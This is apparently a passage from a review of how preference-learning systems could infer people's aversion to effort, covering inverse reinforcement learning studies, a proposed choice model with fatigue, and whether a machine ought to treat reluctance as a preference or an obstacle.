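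A more ambitious approach is to learn both the reward and the behavioural model from the person's actions. Skalse and Abate credit Armstrong and Mindermann with showing in 2018 that this does not work if the learner only looks for the simplest explanation of a single set of behaviour, because some equally simple explanations will be badly wrong. For example, someone who never works for a reward may not want it, or may want it but find the work too hard. The learner needs outside information to tell which is true.

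### Recent attempts to fit effort costs

Preference-learning methods that fit each person's effort-discounting curve seem to be rare, even in 2025 and 2026. Recent research on inferring the physical burden of actions has mostly focused on why people move as they do rather than on which rewards they will work for.

Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) used IRL to explain how 15 people reached for a vertical bar from five starting positions (*Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). They considered seven possible costs, including energy and squared joint torque, and let the weight of each change during the movement. Joint acceleration was by far the most important cost.

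One set of weights for everyone predicted the joint angles better than an earlier method that used separate, constant weights for each person. The researchers report that the average error fell from 15.4 to 11.2 degrees. However, the errors they give for the five starting positions average about 12.5 degrees, so the improvement may be smaller.

The finding suggests that people reach in similar ways, but it does not show that they mind the effort equally. If someone minded every drawback of a movement twice as much, the same movement would still be best for them, so the path of their arm cannot show how much they would have to be paid to make the movement.

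Squared force may not explain movement well in every setting either. *Inverse Optimal Control of Muscle Force Sharing During Pathological Gait* (2025) examined how people with impaired walking divide work between their muscles. The best explanations involved minimising muscle activation or power, while those based on muscle force or stress typically did not do well. The results also generalised poorly from one person to another.

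Some research addresses the behavioural model instead of the effort cost. IRL usually assumes that people already act almost optimally. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) relax this assumption by modelling a person who is still learning how to get what they want. They prove that some methods can infer the person's reward function in this situation, and that in other cases no method can guarantee this. This matters for effort because people may refuse an unfamiliar task until they discover it is easier than they thought.

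The psychiatric test developed by Jaffré and colleagues may be the closest match to a preference learner for everyday effort. It infers a separate value for each of 24 efforts instead of assuming a curve. These values generally predicted held-out choices better than each person's own ratings did, although the improvement was not significant for choices between two efforts. This approach avoids the risk of assuming the wrong curve, but it cannot predict how someone would value an effort they were never asked about, such as climbing ten flights of stairs when they were only asked about five.

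### What a better learner would need

A more realistic learner could start from the equation

log-odds of accepting = b + rA − c(1 + F)Eˢ

where r is reward sensitivity, s sets the curvature, as in the power equation, and F is the person's current fatigue, which combines the recoverable and unrecoverable kinds described earlier. Each person has their own b, r, c and s.

The experiments give reasons for including each part. Grip-force experiments mostly found that each added unit of effort lowered a reward's value by more than the one before, but the results for mental work conflicted, so the learner should estimate the curvature for each kind of work. Without a separate b, the learner may mistake a general reluctance for a dislike of effort. An average value of c would be wrong for most people, since some will do almost any task offered and others almost none. Without F, the learner may conclude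 that a tired person no longer wants something they accepted an hour earlier.

The learner would first estimate these parameters from offers of known rewards, such as money, and then use them to value unknown items:

A = [log-odds − b + c(1 + F)Eˢ] / r

The inferred value is in units of the known reward, so the experimenter doesn't need an absolute scale. The equation still assumes that effort subtracts the same amount from small and large rewards, so the experimenter has to test this with both and let c vary with A if it doesn't hold.

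This flexibility requires better data. As in the accept-or-refuse task, reward and effort have to vary independently, and the offers should range from almost effortless to nearly the maximum. Even then, 80 choices may be too few to estimate the curvature for one person, as Valton and colleagues found when they had to fix one of their two effort terms. Using other people's data to help estimate one person's parameters reduces the noise, but makes an unusual person look more typical. Someone's parameters may also change within weeks, so the learner has to measure them again from time to time.

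Another precaution is to lower the effort required when trying to find out what someone values, because the values that the curves imply differ much less for items that are easy to get. If only hard offers are available, the learner should report the whole range of implied values.

A learner also benefits from recognising behaviour that its model does not explain. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes a robot that estimates choice noise from each push. In one test, a person pushed the robot's arm to keep a cup upright, but the robot's model had no feature for the cup's tilt. With a fixed noise level, the robot wrongly inferred that the person cared about the distance to the table. When it estimated the noise instead, it treated the push as poorly explained and learned less from it. A preference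 learner could likewise become less confident when someone's refusals do not fit its effort curve.

### Whether disliking effort is part of what someone wants

Even a perfect estimate of how much effort lowers a reward's value for someone would not settle how a machine should use it. If the person refuses to work for a reward, the machine could count their dislike of the work as one of their preferences, or as an obstacle to getting what they want.

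Losey and colleagues' equation is compatible with either view. It separates the person's goals for the task from the penalty on pushing, but they acknowledge in a footnote that effort could be another feature of the task with its own weight. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but the views differ on whether the machine should respect the penalty when it decides what would be good for the person.

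There is a strong case for respecting people's aversion to effort. Work can be tiring and unpleasant for the person who does it. Someone who would rather sit in the garden than climb a mountain for the view is getting what they want. A machine that ignored effort might push people into tasks they would reasonably regret. Effort aversion can also protect people from exhaustion. Jaffré and colleagues found that people with more fatigue tended to find everyday efforts more unpleasant, and tired people often have good reason to do less.

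People also sometimes want to do things that they cannot bring themselves to do. In Skalse and Abate's gym example, the person discounts delayed rewards and costs hyperbolically. Before they buy the membership, buying it, exercising and enjoying the benefits is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home for 0. Once they have bought it, exercising and enjoying the benefits is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. The exercise takes the same effort as when they made the plan, but it is now immediate. Skalse and Abate note that there is more than one way to define the best choice for such a person, so a machine meant to help them has to choose which point of view to use.

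Apathy makes it harder to infer what someone values from the effort they accept. Jaffré and colleagues distinguish apathetic people who respond too weakly to outcomes from those who are too sensitive to the demands of an action. Someone who would like to see their friends may still refuse because the trip feels overwhelming, so the refusal doesn't show a lack of interest. Medication made people with Parkinson's disease more willing to work for rewards, which suggests that their earlier refusals did not reflect a settled judgement about what the rewards were worth.

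But a change after medication does not prove that the earlier preference was false. Drugs can also change appetite, and a person's hunger is real both before and after. For the same reason, fluctuation is not a good test of whether a preference is real. If apathy has made the reward itself less attractive, the person may not want it now, even if they used to and would like to want it again.

The choice between these views can reverse a decision. The reluctant person from earlier, with b = −1 and c = 2.2, accepts an offer worth 5 that requires an effort of 0.9 43% of the time. If the machine treats their general reluctance as an obstacle and sets b to zero, it will predict that they would accept 67% of the time without that reluctance. It might then encourage them to do something they usually refuse.

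Often the machine can avoid the issue by making the task easier. If it can bring the reward without burdening anyone, both views support doing so, unless the person values the work itself. The disagreement matters most when nobody else can do the work, as with exercise or physiotherapy. In those cases, the machine could ask the person in advance whether they want encouragement later. A yes is good evidence that they see their later reluctance as an obstacle. Silence is weaker evidence that they don't, because an apathetic person may find even asking for help too much effort.
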